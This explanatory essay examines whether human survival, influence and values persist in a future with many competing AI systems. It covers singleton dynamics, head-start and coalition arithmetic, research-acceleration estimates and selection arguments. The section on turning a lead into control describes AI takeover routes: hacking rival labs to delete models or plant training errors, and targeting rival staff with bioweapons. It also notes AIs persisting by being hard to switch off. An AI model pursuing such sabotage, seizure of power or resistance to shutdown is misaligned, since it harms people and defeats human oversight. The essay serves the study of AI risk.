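# Whether human values persist and matter in a future with many advanced AI agents

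## What would it mean for human values to persist?

If artificial intelligence (AI) keeps advancing, there may be many powerful AI systems that trade, compete and cooperate, with none in charge. In January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge began a series of blog posts on this possibility. He asked how far humanity or its values could persist in such a world, depending on how well alignment succeeds, meaning the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Earlier writing on AI risk mostly assumed that one system would pull ahead of all the others and that its goals would then determine what happens. Millidge calls that picture "AI monotheism" and the one with many powerful systems "AI polytheism".

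The "or" in his question matters because humanity could survive while its values fade, and some of those values could outlive humanity. Two people who give opposite answers may expect the same events and disagree only about what counts as survival.

### The basic terms

In a multipolar future, several or many AI systems, or groups of people backed by AI, hold power, and none can overrule all the others. Beren places such futures on a scale from an oligopoly of a few AIs in rough balance to a "fully diluted" world with an almost endless number of them, where the tools of economics and evolutionary biology fit better than the analysis of moves and countermoves among a few players.

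The alternative is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. The definition covers a machine dictator, but also a democratic world republic, and perhaps a single moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. A singleton can also contain a great variety of agents with their own goals, so the number of agents doesn't determine whether a world is a singleton or multipolar. A billion AIs form a singleton if they live under one law that none of them can break, and even two rival AIs make a world multipolar if neither can subdue the other. Beren uses the word more narrowly, for one ultimate AI that controls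 everything.

An aligned AI is one whose goals fit those of the people its makers built it to serve. This definition doesn't specify who those people are, so an AI that faithfully helps its owner cheat the neighbours is aligned with the owner, though not with the neighbours. In the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Beren (2026) treats alignment as a matter of degree. He expects people to align AIs to different things and hopes that the overlap will be decent for humans in general. Whether it is depends largely on which values overlap. If three AIs serve three owners who agree only that murder is wrong and contracts are binding, their shared values protect life and property but give no reason to help a stranger who owns nothing and needs help.

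Selection is the process by which variants that copy themselves faster or grow faster come to make up more of a population. No individual has to change for this to happen. Suppose two groups of AIs start at equal size. One grows by 10% a year, and the other grows by 9% because it spends part of its income on people. The faster group makes up 71% of the total after 100 years and 99% after 500, even if every AI in the slower group still cares about people as much as it did at the start. Bostrom saw no firm reason to suppose that such pressures always push in desirable directions. A separate worry is value drift, a gradual change in values that nobody chose. The values of AIs that keep learning from one another might drift, and Beren thinks that almost any random direction would lead the AIs away from alignment with people.

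Human values are what people care about, from inborn drives such as affection to learned ideals such as justice. Beren counts play, curiosity, anger and envy among the drives, and finds versions of them in many animals. Societies teach the ideals, such as kindness, duty, honour and piety. Beren adds that people who want to align AI mostly have the cooperative ideals in mind, not the selfish reasons behind much of what people do. So "human values" usually refers to only some of the things people care about. Hardly anyone would call a future full of envy a success, even though envy is a human drive.

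### Four things that can persist

"Persist" can mean at least four things. People may go on living (survival). What people want may continue to shape events (influence). AIs may hold values that people would recognise as similar to their own (resemblance). And the future may contain things worth having, such as happy conscious lives (worth). Each of these can hold while another fails.

In one hypothetical future, AIs run the economy and keep ten billion people alive and comfortable, but no human has any influence. The AIs decide where people live and how many children they have, and elections still take place but change nothing.

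Survival is a matter of degree. In *Varieties of Doom*, the essayist JDP gives the example of American horses, whose number peaked at about 26.5 million around 1920, as cars were taking over their work, and stood at 6.7 million in 2023. The same proportional fall would return the human population of the United States to its 1906 level. People would be far from extinct, but this falls well short of what most people mean when they hope that humanity will survive.

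Humans could have influence without surviving. For example, the last human might leave her fortune in trust, and loyal AIs that feel nothing might follow her instructions to polish her statue for ten thousand years. Human wishes would have steered events for longer than ever before, but no people would be left, and nothing on the planet could enjoy the statue.

Values that resemble ours could also outlast people. A federation of AIs might keep its promises, help members in trouble and punish cheats, but admit only those who can return a favour at machine speed. People can't, so they would starve when the federation bought up the farmland. Its ethics would still resemble those of many human societies, which have been decent to members and merciless to outsiders. Whether the federation would have any worth of its own is a separate question. The AIs might feel nothing, just as a company can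 honour contracts and guard its reputation without feeling anything.

In the last case, people are long gone, and minds descended from weather-forecasting software live in the oceans and take intense pleasure in slow changes of temperature. They have no friendships, no notion of fairness and no interest in where they came from. If happy conscious life is good whatever form it takes, this future contains a great deal of good but almost nothing that people would recognise as their values. Beren raises a milder version, in which AIs can read one another's minds. Deception might then become impossible, and the many human values that exist to deter cheating would lose their purpose. He allows that losing these values might be good.

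*Introducing Better Futures*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses two different categories. "Surviving" means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, the lasting loss of people's ability to shape what happens to them. "Flourishing" means the quality of the future if people avoid those catastrophes. This is a sensible way to compare priorities, but "surviving" combines staying alive with keeping influence, and the people in the reserve are alive but have no influence.

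These differences can reverse a decision. JDP imagines choosing between two buttons. The first carries a 15% chance of a disaster, such as nuclear war, that kills about 95% of people and leaves the survivors permanently without industry. The second carries a 10% chance that AIs kill everyone and then spread through the universe. He would press the second if the AIs were a successor species close to people in temperament, because he values their future at 70% of what humanity could have achieved. He would press the first if they were paperclip maximisers, machines that convert all matter into something pointless. Someone who cared most about preventing human extinction would press the first in both cases, because even the disaster would leave some people alive for thousands of years.

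Worth is the hardest of the four to estimate, and the same essay shows why. JDP assigned probabilities to six properties that would lead people to see AI successors as valuable, including consciousness (about 80%), care for others, a capacity for boredom and active learning. He multiplied these to get a 46% chance that all six would be present, then lowered it to one in three because the list was incomplete. He also multiplied the chances that each property would be missing, which gave a probability of about four in ten million that nothing of value would remain.

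Readers of the essay objected that multiplying the probabilities works only if the properties are independent. If the properties tend to be present or absent together, both products are too low. One reader raised a more fundamental objection, citing AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that losing any single essential property brings the value of the future close to zero. On that view, the chance of a nearly worthless future is the chance that at least one property is missing, which is 54% using the same six numbers. No experiment could show whether four in ten million or 54% is right, because the disagreement is about what makes a future worth having, not what the AIs will be like.

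### Labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that, at the limits of technology, AI will very likely do almost every kind of work better than humans can. He thinks this still leaves the fate of human values open, because labour is distinct from the values that direct it, and both are distinct from the things those values are about.

His example is a parent who hires a guard to protect their children while they sleep. The guard supplies the labour, and the parent's care for the children directs it. The children do nothing to protect themselves, and the parent may be hopeless in a fight, but neither fact makes the children less safe.

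In most jobs today the three are closely linked, since people work largely for their own welfare. AI could separate them. Carlsmith describes a common vision in which each person has an AI assistant that earns money, fends off rivals and brings back resources for the person to spend. In that world human labour no longer matters, but humans keep their influence. He finds the vision odd and in many ways doubtful, but it is coherent, which is enough to show that the end of competitive human labour does not by itself mean the end of human influence.

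It does remove something that influence now depends on, and the guard example helps show how the arrangement could fail. The guard might stop following orders, which is the problem alignment research tries to solve. The parent might run out of money. Most people live on what they earn, so in an economy of AI workers they would need some other claim on resources. Or the guard might be loyal and well paid and still lose, because he has to stay beside the children while an attacker with nobody to protect can go anywhere. In that last case the disadvantage comes from the values themselves, so better alignment would not remove it.

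Work may also matter for its own sake. JDP divides AI "doom" into seven layers. The outermost is a world where machines satisfy every human desire better than another human could, so nobody needs anybody. People in such a world could be alive and in control and still find that their lives had lost much of their worth.

Carlsmith connects the four outcomes by also assuming that, over the long run, good things exist mainly because agents with some power care about them and bring them about. If so, lasting value depends on people keeping some influence over events or on the AIs that replace them wanting something good. The happy minds in the ocean would then be a lucky accident, and perhaps a short-lived one. He grants that the assumption is not obvious.

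### Where each outcome is at stake

The main questions about a multipolar future matter more for some of the four outcomes than for others. For instance, an answer that is reassuring about resemblance may leave survival just as uncertain.

| Question | Outcomes most at stake | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be many powerful AIs or one? | All four | The goals of a singleton could settle all of them at once; among many AIs they can come apart |
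| Does competition remove values that do not help to win? | Resemblance, worth | Affection, leisure or even consciousness might cost more than they earn |
| Can agents with good values keep up with ruthless ones? | Influence, worth | Values steer little if holding them means losing |
| Could competition produce values that people recognise? | Resemblance | AIs might come to cooperate with one another whether or not they include people |
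| What do experiments with groups of AI agents show? | Resemblance | Researchers can observe how agents treat one another, but not whether they feel anything |
| What changes when minds can be copied, merged and built from parts? | Influence, resemblance, worth | Votes, bargains and the counting of happy lives all presuppose separate individuals |
| Could brain-computer interfaces keep people influential? | Influence | Faster links to machines might let people take part in decisions that would otherwise pass them by |
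| Can people keep influence through ownership, government and culture? | Influence, survival | People who cannot earn a living need some other claim on food, land and energy |
| Could competition be limited enough to preserve human values? | All four | Limits could protect any of them, but whoever enforces the limits gains power over the rest |

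## Will there be many powerful AIs or one?

If a single dominant AI had good goals, people might keep their lives, their influence and much else. If its goals were bad, nobody would have the power to correct them, so its makers would have to get alignment right on the first attempt. With many AIs of similar strength, a badly aligned one does limited damage as long as the others can contain it, and developers can apply what they learn from it to the next one. But competition among the AIs may erode good values even if every AI starts out with them.

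Whether there will be many powerful AIs or one depends largely on whether one AI, or the group behind it, can gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take complete control. Beren argues that an AI that wants to rule alone would have to improve itself far beyond its rivals and turn that superiority into control before they catch up. He tentatively thinks it would probably fail. Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton was more likely than not. The two views are compatible because Beren is considering the first years or decades of advanced AI, while Bostrom was considering the eventual outcome.

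### What a head start is worth

In recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI systems helps build the next. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every d months, and its rivals follow the same path L months behind. The leader is then L/d doublings ahead, or 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rivals.

A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as a follower if capability doubles every six months, 8 times if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times if it doubles every week. This advantage depends only on the ratio of the lead to the doubling time, so a three-month lead with weekly doublings gives the same advantage as a lead of six and a half years with doublings every six months.

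Early writers on AI risk often imagined that an AI's capability would double in seconds to hours, because they expected it to think at the speed of a computer chip, billions of steps a second. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (word fragments) a second, and developers commonly need three to six months to train a successor. If a training cycle takes four months and makes the AI 50% more capable, its capability doubles in about seven months. A developer with a three-month lead would then still be in its first cycle when its rivals reached the point where it had started.

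Some improvements come faster than that. Developers can rewrite the software around a model, such as its tools and memory, without training a new one, and future AIs might pick up skills as they work, as people do. Chips and power stations still take months or years to build, no matter how capable the AI is.

The formula also assumes constant returns, meaning that an AI with four times the capability improves four times as much each month. With diminishing returns it might improve only twice as much, and with increasing returns eight times as much. Capability C grows at a rate proportional to C^p, where p is 1/2 in the diminishing case, 1 in the constant case and 3/2 in the increasing case. The table shows the leader's advantage over a rival three months behind, if capability initially grows at a rate that would double it in six months.

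| Months since the leader began | Diminishing returns | Constant returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 12 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 2.4 |
| 17 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 112 |
| 60 | 1.08 | 1.41 | no answer |

With diminishing returns, the leader stays three months ahead, but that lead gives it a smaller and smaller advantage. With increasing returns, a small lead grows faster and faster. In that case the equation gives infinite capability soon after month 17, so in practice a shortage of chips, energy or ideas would have to stop the growth before then.

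Beren leans towards diminishing returns. One reason is the scaling laws, the observed patterns relating a model's performance to the resources spent on training it. In these patterns, each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the resources. Another reason is that algorithms seem to have improved by a steady percentage each year even though the field grew very fast. He admits that none of this evidence comes from AIs improving themselves.

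Capability also has no natural unit, and an AI that is eight times as capable would not necessarily be eight times as powerful. Among people, intelligence is only weakly correlated with political or military power.

### Turning a lead into control

The quickest way to use a lead is probably a cyberattack. An AI that broke into a rival laboratory could delete the rival's models, or add small errors to its code so that training kept going wrong for no visible reason. This sabotage lengthens L. With monthly doublings, setting a rival back by nine months raises a factor of 8 to about 4,000. Beren thinks defenders generally have the advantage in computer security, especially if they have strong AIs of their own, but he suspects that an AI would be very good at breaking in after a long run of self-improvement.

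Other methods are slower. An AI might need weeks or months to prepare a biological weapon against the staff of rival projects, and it would have to work in secret while its targets could look for treatments openly. Buying all the rivals' chips and hiring all their researchers, or winning enough political influence to ban their work, would probably take longer than a lead measured in months.

Rivals may also try to stop a takeover before it happens. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post about projects that the Foresight Institute would like to fund, points out that several powers already have weapons that could destroy civilisation. If they believed that one project was about to take over the world, they might attack it while they still could. The project would therefore also have to hide its progress or disarm these powers.

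Beren concludes that safety work pushes the world towards having many AIs, which could be more dangerous than having one good one. Secure computers, defences against engineered diseases and close supervision of AI systems make it harder for a misaligned AI to seize power, but they also stop an aligned AI from removing dangerous rivals. He also argues that anyone who expects a singleton to be bad has a reason to race even without hope of winning, because finishing a close second shortens the time the winner has to take over.

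A large drawback missing from the case for racing is that a close race also pressures every laboratory to spend less time on safety and could produce several misaligned AIs instead of one. The paradox is real, but it is a poor reason to weaken defences, because good defences work against every attacker and nobody can yet reliably tell which AI would use its victory well.

### Coalitions against the leader

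A small lead could compound into dominance without a single decisive move, because more resources usually bring faster growth. Beren compares this with strategy games such as *Civilization*, where a player who is slightly ahead takes more land, supports more cities and soldiers, and eventually becomes too strong to beat. Large human organisations lose much of this benefit because their members misunderstand one another and pursue their own interests. Copies of one AI could share goals and exchange information directly, so they might keep the advantages of size for much longer.

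In games between several people, though, the player in front often loses, because the others see that the leader is about to win and join forces. Suppose the leader has 40% of all power and two rivals have 30% each. The leader would beat either rival alone but lose to both together, 60 to 40. If strengths simply add up, a leader has to be more than twice as strong as each of two equal rivals to beat them together, or more than five times as strong as each of five. So a leader 1.4 times as strong as each rival would lose to two of them, while one 8 times as strong would beat seven, and one 8,000 times as strong would beat any coalition that is likely to form.

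Under the head-start formula, if there is an endless line of rivals, each three months behind the one in front, the threshold is a capability doubling time of three months. At that rate, the rivals have a half, a quarter, an eighth of the leader's strength and so on, which adds up to exactly the leader's own. If capability doubles faster, the leader can beat all of them together, and if it doubles more slowly, a large enough coalition can beat the leader.

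Coalitions are less reliable in practice than in this arithmetic. The leader might conceal its strength or win over one member by offering it a share of the winnings, and each member would prefer the others to do the fighting. In Beren's experience of such games, the alliances eventually settle into two blocs of almost equal strength that fight for the rest of the game. AIs might do better by dividing resources according to their power, or even by merging into one agent, which would create a singleton without a war.

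This reasoning applies to a few AIs that can watch one another. In a vast population, no AI can keep track of all the others, and none gains much by using its own resources to stop an upstart that threatens everyone equally. Order then depends more on shared institutions, such as laws and markets, than on alliances. But many AIs can still amount to only a few powers. If five companies each run a million copies of a model, and the copies obey their company, the world has five powers. It would have millions only if the copies developed separate goals or their owners lost control of them.

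If there are only a few powerful AIs, people might still have some influence. A reader of the Foresight post suggested that people who could never defeat a superintelligent AI might decide a conflict between two evenly matched ones. If the AIs had 49% and 48% of all power and people had the remaining 3%, both AIs would want people on their side. If one AI were eight times as strong as the other, neither would have much reason to care what people wanted.

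### How one AI might still win

In a 2023 post, *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, Beren argued that a single AI was unlikely to dominate, because neural networks have to train costly successors and slightly worse but cheaper AIs would remain competitive. One commenter replied that AIs don't have to be cleverer than people to outpace them, only faster. AIs that think 20 to 100 times faster than people could do at least 20 to 100 years' worth of research in a year, and use it to design hardware that would run them faster still. The commenter estimated that going from the first AI capable of open-ended research to an AI civilisation a million years old might take only one to four years.

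On the lower figures alone, a three-month lead amounts to between 5 and 25 years of thought. Another reader objected that the right comparison is with all of humanity, not one person. The commenter answered that perhaps 100,000 to a million people matter for scientific progress, and that running that many AIs at once looked feasible. But the commenter accepted that existing chip factories were the main bottleneck.

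The reply makes a good case that AIs could outpace people, but a weaker one that a single AI would outpace its rivals, since they would think just as fast. Speed of thought helps the leader pull away only if thinking is the main limit on progress. If experiments and training runs are the limit, an AI that could do 25 years of thinking in three months would spend most of that time waiting for results.

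Expansion into space could give one AI a second chance to dominate. Attackers have to cross enormous distances while defenders prepare, so an AI that has settled a distant region is very hard to dislodge. If one AI could stop its rivals from launching self-copying probes, for instance by controlling most of the Sun's energy, it could end up with nearly everything within reach while its rivals survived around the Earth. Beren thinks the blockade would have to last for thousands or even millions of years, until the AI's own probes were secure. Its rivals would have a long time to form a coalition against it, but a balance of power on Earth would also have to hold for that long.

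A singleton could also form without any race. Bostrom pointed to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. He thought that better surveillance and lie detection could continue the trend, while encryption could work against it. This path doesn't require a decisive lead, so an evenly matched race wouldn't rule out a singleton.

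### How close the leading laboratories are

The leading AI companies look closely matched in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one Capabilities Index. In October the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 169, and Google's best, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November). OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, and *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) put the two companies level at about 174. Anthropic's lead among public models on the index therefore lasted at most eight days.

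Which model ranks first also depends on the test. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first overall but GPT-6.2 Astra first in robotics and in carrying out scientific research workflows. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work but called it bad at software engineering.

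Chinese laboratories are further back, though estimates differ. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that their models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3% in October, the smallest on record.

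These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a small percentage gap can represent many months of progress. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model, one that anybody can download, scored 160 in October, 6% below the leaders' 171. Mantell and Stewart count that gap as six to seven months. China's shortage of hardware may matter more in the long run. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

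If capability doubled every six months, an eight-day lead would mean about 3% more capability, and a nine-month lead would mean 2.8 times as much. Neither lead looks decisive against several rivals, though the nine-month lead could become decisive if doubling times fell sharply.

Public models are an imperfect guide to the real gaps between laboratories, which decide when to release them. Parekh notes that OpenAI already has an unreleased model that scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra on the company's own measure of how well a model predicts text. Both sides of the debate would also predict today's close race. People who expect a singleton think the leading laboratories will stay close until self-improvement takes off in one of them. Even so, Beren observes that opinion has followed the state of the race. The idea of a single ruling AI was dominant when OpenAI was years ahead and lost support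 once OpenAI had competitors.

### How far AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence on self-improvement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change.

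The figure is more uncertain than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

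Doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reasons that progress comes from computing power and better methods, so if computing power hasn't grown faster, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so the boost to labour must be four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises her estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times, a figure METR considers unreliable.

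Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her own calculation gives a reason to doubt this, because doubling the pace takes about ten times the labour. By the same square-root rule, AIs that thought a hundred times faster than people would improve methods only about ten times as fast, unless experiments also became faster.

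People also still do essential parts of the work. METR stressed that AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most critical stages of training entirely on its own, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*研究称Anthropic模型改进速度接近翻倍*, 2026). Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra real tasks from its own work, and neither met its standard for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but adds that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

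The balance between laboratories depends heavily on whether they all speed up together. Suppose again that capability doubles every six months and the leader is three months ahead. If everyone's doubling time falls to three months and the lead stays the same, the leader goes from 1.4 times as capable as each rival to twice as capable, just enough to match two equal rivals combined. If only the leader speeds up, it is 5.7 times as capable as each rival after a year.

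METR studied one company, so we can't tell from its results which of these is happening. OpenAI's quick response to Fable 5.2 suggests that Anthropic isn't accelerating alone. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the report was published. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently believes it knows something useful that they don't.

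## Does competition remove values that do not help to win?

If no AI becomes powerful enough to rule the rest, many AIs will keep competing for customers, chips and energy. According to the argument from selection, those that put everything they earn into growth will crowd out those that spend part of it on things that bring no return, such as looking after people who can no longer support themselves, or enjoying themselves.

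Bostrom gave the argument its classic form in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued against the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it has already produced minds and civilisation. He thought past progress was weak evidence for this. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of planets, observers would exist only on the rest, and they would look back on billions of years of apparent progress. Even a reliable trend can also end when the conditions behind it change.

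### Minds without consciousness, or without leisure

Bostrom imagined a future with uploads, computer copies of human brains detailed enough to think as the originals did. In his first scenario, engineers learn to separate the parts of an upload's mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that is mediocre at arithmetic rents a module that is excellent at it. Later it rents one for language, and eventually one that makes its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing all this themselves enjoy it, but they produce less than their rivals and are slowly outcompeted. In the end, nothing that resembles a human mind may remain, and possibly nothing conscious that could benefit from the economy, even though it could be richer and more inventive than ever.

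This scenario requires the most efficient minds to be very unlike ours. Bostrom admitted that a mathematics module might need a language module tailored to fit it, which might need other tailored modules, until the best package was roughly as complex as a human mind, but he saw no strong reason to count on this. The scenario also assumes that a mind can lose consciousness without performing worse, and nobody knows whether that is true.

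The second scenario doesn't depend on either assumption. The workers stay conscious but give up humour, love, games, art and friendship. People have a taste for these things because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not help in a different economy. The fittest worker might be one that does nothing but drab, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

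Competition among people is nowhere near that harsh today. Bostrom argues that this is because human desires are not adapted to the modern world. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly any men do. People also reproduce slowly, so for two centuries the economy has grown faster than the population and average incomes have risen. An upload or an AI, by contrast, can make a copy that is ready to work at once, so its population could double in days. No economy could grow that fast for long. Even a civilisation that spread through space at the speed of light would gain resources much more slowly than an exponentially growing population would use them.

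The economist Robin Hanson, who analysed the economics of uploads in 1994, describes an emulation economy in which copying drives down wages. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run an upload that earns $50 an hour. Anyone who makes another copy gains $49 an hour, so people keep making copies until the extra workers have driven the wage down to about $1. That is the Malthusian limit, where a population has grown until resources can only just support it. A few uploads willing to copy themselves are enough to bring this about, even without a cruel employer. A subsistence wage need not mean a miserable life, since a worker might need little and like its job. But it leaves nothing to spend on activities that don't earn money.

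Bostrom considered whether advanced minds might keep art and play as signals of strength. Animals and people do many extravagant things, from growing peacock tails to writing poetry, and one explanation is that weak individuals can't fake them. He doubted that this would preserve art and play. Much of this display serves to attract mates, which minds that copy themselves don't need. Having an auditor inspect a mind directly would also take fewer resources than an extravagant performance, much as banks already check a borrower's statements and not their watch. And some extravagant signals are worthless in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, publicly destroyed their wealth.

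He did not forecast either scenario, but he thought that if such outcomes were the default, only a singleton could reliably prevent them.

### What has held competition back so far

Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, generalized the argument. On this view, human values persist because various constraints make them useful, or at least not too great a disadvantage, and technology is removing those constraints. People can't connect their brains, rewrite their desires or copy the best worker a million times. Each of these limits keeps human minds within a small region of all possible minds.

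Sotala's main example is an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. He put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. The virus normally needs genes for building a protein coat, but in the dish those genes only slowed down copying. As Sotala tells it, the RNA shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations. Fish that settle in dark caves lose their eyes for a similar reason.

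The experiment shows how thoroughly selection can remove what has become useless, but the dish was an unusually simple environment. One reader compared it with Tierra, a computer world in which self-copying programs also shrank, and noted that those programs had nothing to do except reproduce, so they had no values to lose. An AI in an economy has to find customers, keep agreements and solve problems nobody has seen before. It will need far more than the equivalent of 220 bases, though we can't infer from this whether any of what it needs will resemble human values.

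In the essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander added that agents may see the loss coming, hate it and still be unable to stop it. He imagined rats living comfortably on an island and making art. Once the population reaches the limit of the food supply, a sect that gives up art to spend more time foraging loses fewer of its young. The other rats have to do the same or die out. Once every rat has given up art, none has an advantage over the others. Alexander found the same pattern in arms races, in sweatshops and in places that compete for businesses by cutting taxes.

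He also asked why the world isn't already much worse, and gave four reasons. Sometimes there are more resources than the population can use. Human bodies have limits, so an employer gains nothing by denying workers all sleep. Companies and politicians often win by giving customers and voters what they want. And people coordinate through laws, customs and friendships. AI could weaken the first three, in which case much would depend on coordination. AIs can be copied quickly, which uses up spare resources. Machines don't sleep, and a company whose workers and customers are all machines has no commercial reason to please people.

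### Do the conditions for selection hold for AI systems?

The biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions that together are enough for natural selection: individuals vary, their successors tend to resemble them, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, examined whether AI meets each one.

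Variation is the easiest to establish. Several companies already build rival models, and their customers adapt them to different jobs. Firms may also give their AIs different rules, such as never breaking the law or just not getting caught. Hendrycks also expects groups of specialised AIs to do better than groups of identical ones, which would keep AIs varied.

Inheritance can fail even when reproduction is fast. If every couple in a religious sect has ten children but only two of the ten stay in the sect, it never grows. AIs can pass on their traits much more reliably, because a copy can be exact. Even a model that a company trains from scratch reuses earlier designs, data and training methods. But companies also borrow ideas from one another and sometimes redesign a system completely. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that this mixes lines of descent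 and makes the process less like evolution in animals, where small changes pass from parents to offspring.

The third condition clearly holds too, since some models attract millions of users and others disappear. Usefulness is one cause of the difference, but Hendrycks adds that merely seeming useful may work as well. An AI might also last longer because it is awkward to switch off. A company will probably keep an AI that runs half its operations over one it can easily remove.

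An equation that biologists use for any evolving population, the Price equation, separates two things that can change the average of a trait z. If w is the number of successors that each individual leaves, and a bar marks an average, then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

The first term measures selection, and the second measures any change between an individual and its successors. Suppose half of all AIs spend 10% of their income on people and half spend nothing, so the average is 5%. If the generous ones leave 90 copies for every 100 that the others leave, the average falls to about 4.74% in one round. If developers also edit every new copy to spend 0.26 percentage points more, the average stays at 5%. So even when all three conditions hold, selection may be weak, and editing may cancel it.

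Hendrycks argues that selection will favour selfish AIs. By "selfish" he means behaving in ways that spread an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends to. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word even to an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. Under such a broad definition, it is unsurprising that selfish AIs spread. It is harder to show that what spreads will be bad for people, and how bad it will be.

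### How fast would generosity disappear?

A small model illustrates how quickly competition could remove such values. Suppose that "givers" give a share s of their growth to people and "misers" give none. After the misers have doubled n times, their number has grown by a factor of 2^n and the number of givers by 2^((1−s)n). The number of givers per miser has therefore fallen by a factor of 2^(sn), which means it halves every 1/s doublings of the misers.

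If givers begin as 99% of the population, they outnumber non-givers 99 to 1, and that ratio must halve about 6.6 times before the two groups are equal. This takes about 660 doublings if giving slows growth by 1%, and about 66 if it slows growth by 10%. The table shows the share of the population who are still givers.

| Doublings of the misers | Cost of 1% | Cost of 10% | Cost of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
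| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 75.6% |
| 44 | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.002% |
| 66 | 98.4% | about 50% | almost none |
| 660 | about 50% | almost none | almost none |

Growing from humanity's present energy use to the entire output of the Sun would take roughly 44 doublings, which is why the table includes that row. Over that much growth, a cost of 1% would make almost no difference, and a cost of 10% would still leave the givers a large majority. Only a very large cost would nearly eliminate them. The 660 doublings could never happen as growth, because after fewer than 300 a single AI would have more copies than there are atoms in the observable universe.

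But selection doesn't stop when growth does. In a full world, new AIs can appear only as old ones disappear. If givers leave 99 successors for every 100 that misers leave, a 99% majority of givers falls to half in about 460 rounds of replacement. That would take more than four centuries if AIs lasted a year each, but only 15 months if they lasted a day. Hendrycks similarly argues that the speed of selection depends on the number of generations, and that AIs could go through millions in a human lifetime.

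The two phases match two meanings of "outcompeted" that Bostrom distinguished. While there is room to grow, givers can grow in number every year while their share of the total shrinks. In a full world, their numbers fall, and they may die out. Bostrom thought even a shrinking share would be a disaster, because most of the universe's resources would go to agents that did nothing worthwhile with them. Someone who cares mainly about human survival has much less reason to mind a shrinking share.

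In the model, starting with fewer misers also helps little. Cutting their initial share ten-thousandfold, from one in a hundred to one in a million, only triples the time until they make up half the population. New misers can also keep appearing. Bostrom thought that advanced minds could prevent random copying errors, but not all the unexpected effects of learning, adding new abilities and combining modules.

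### What the model leaves out

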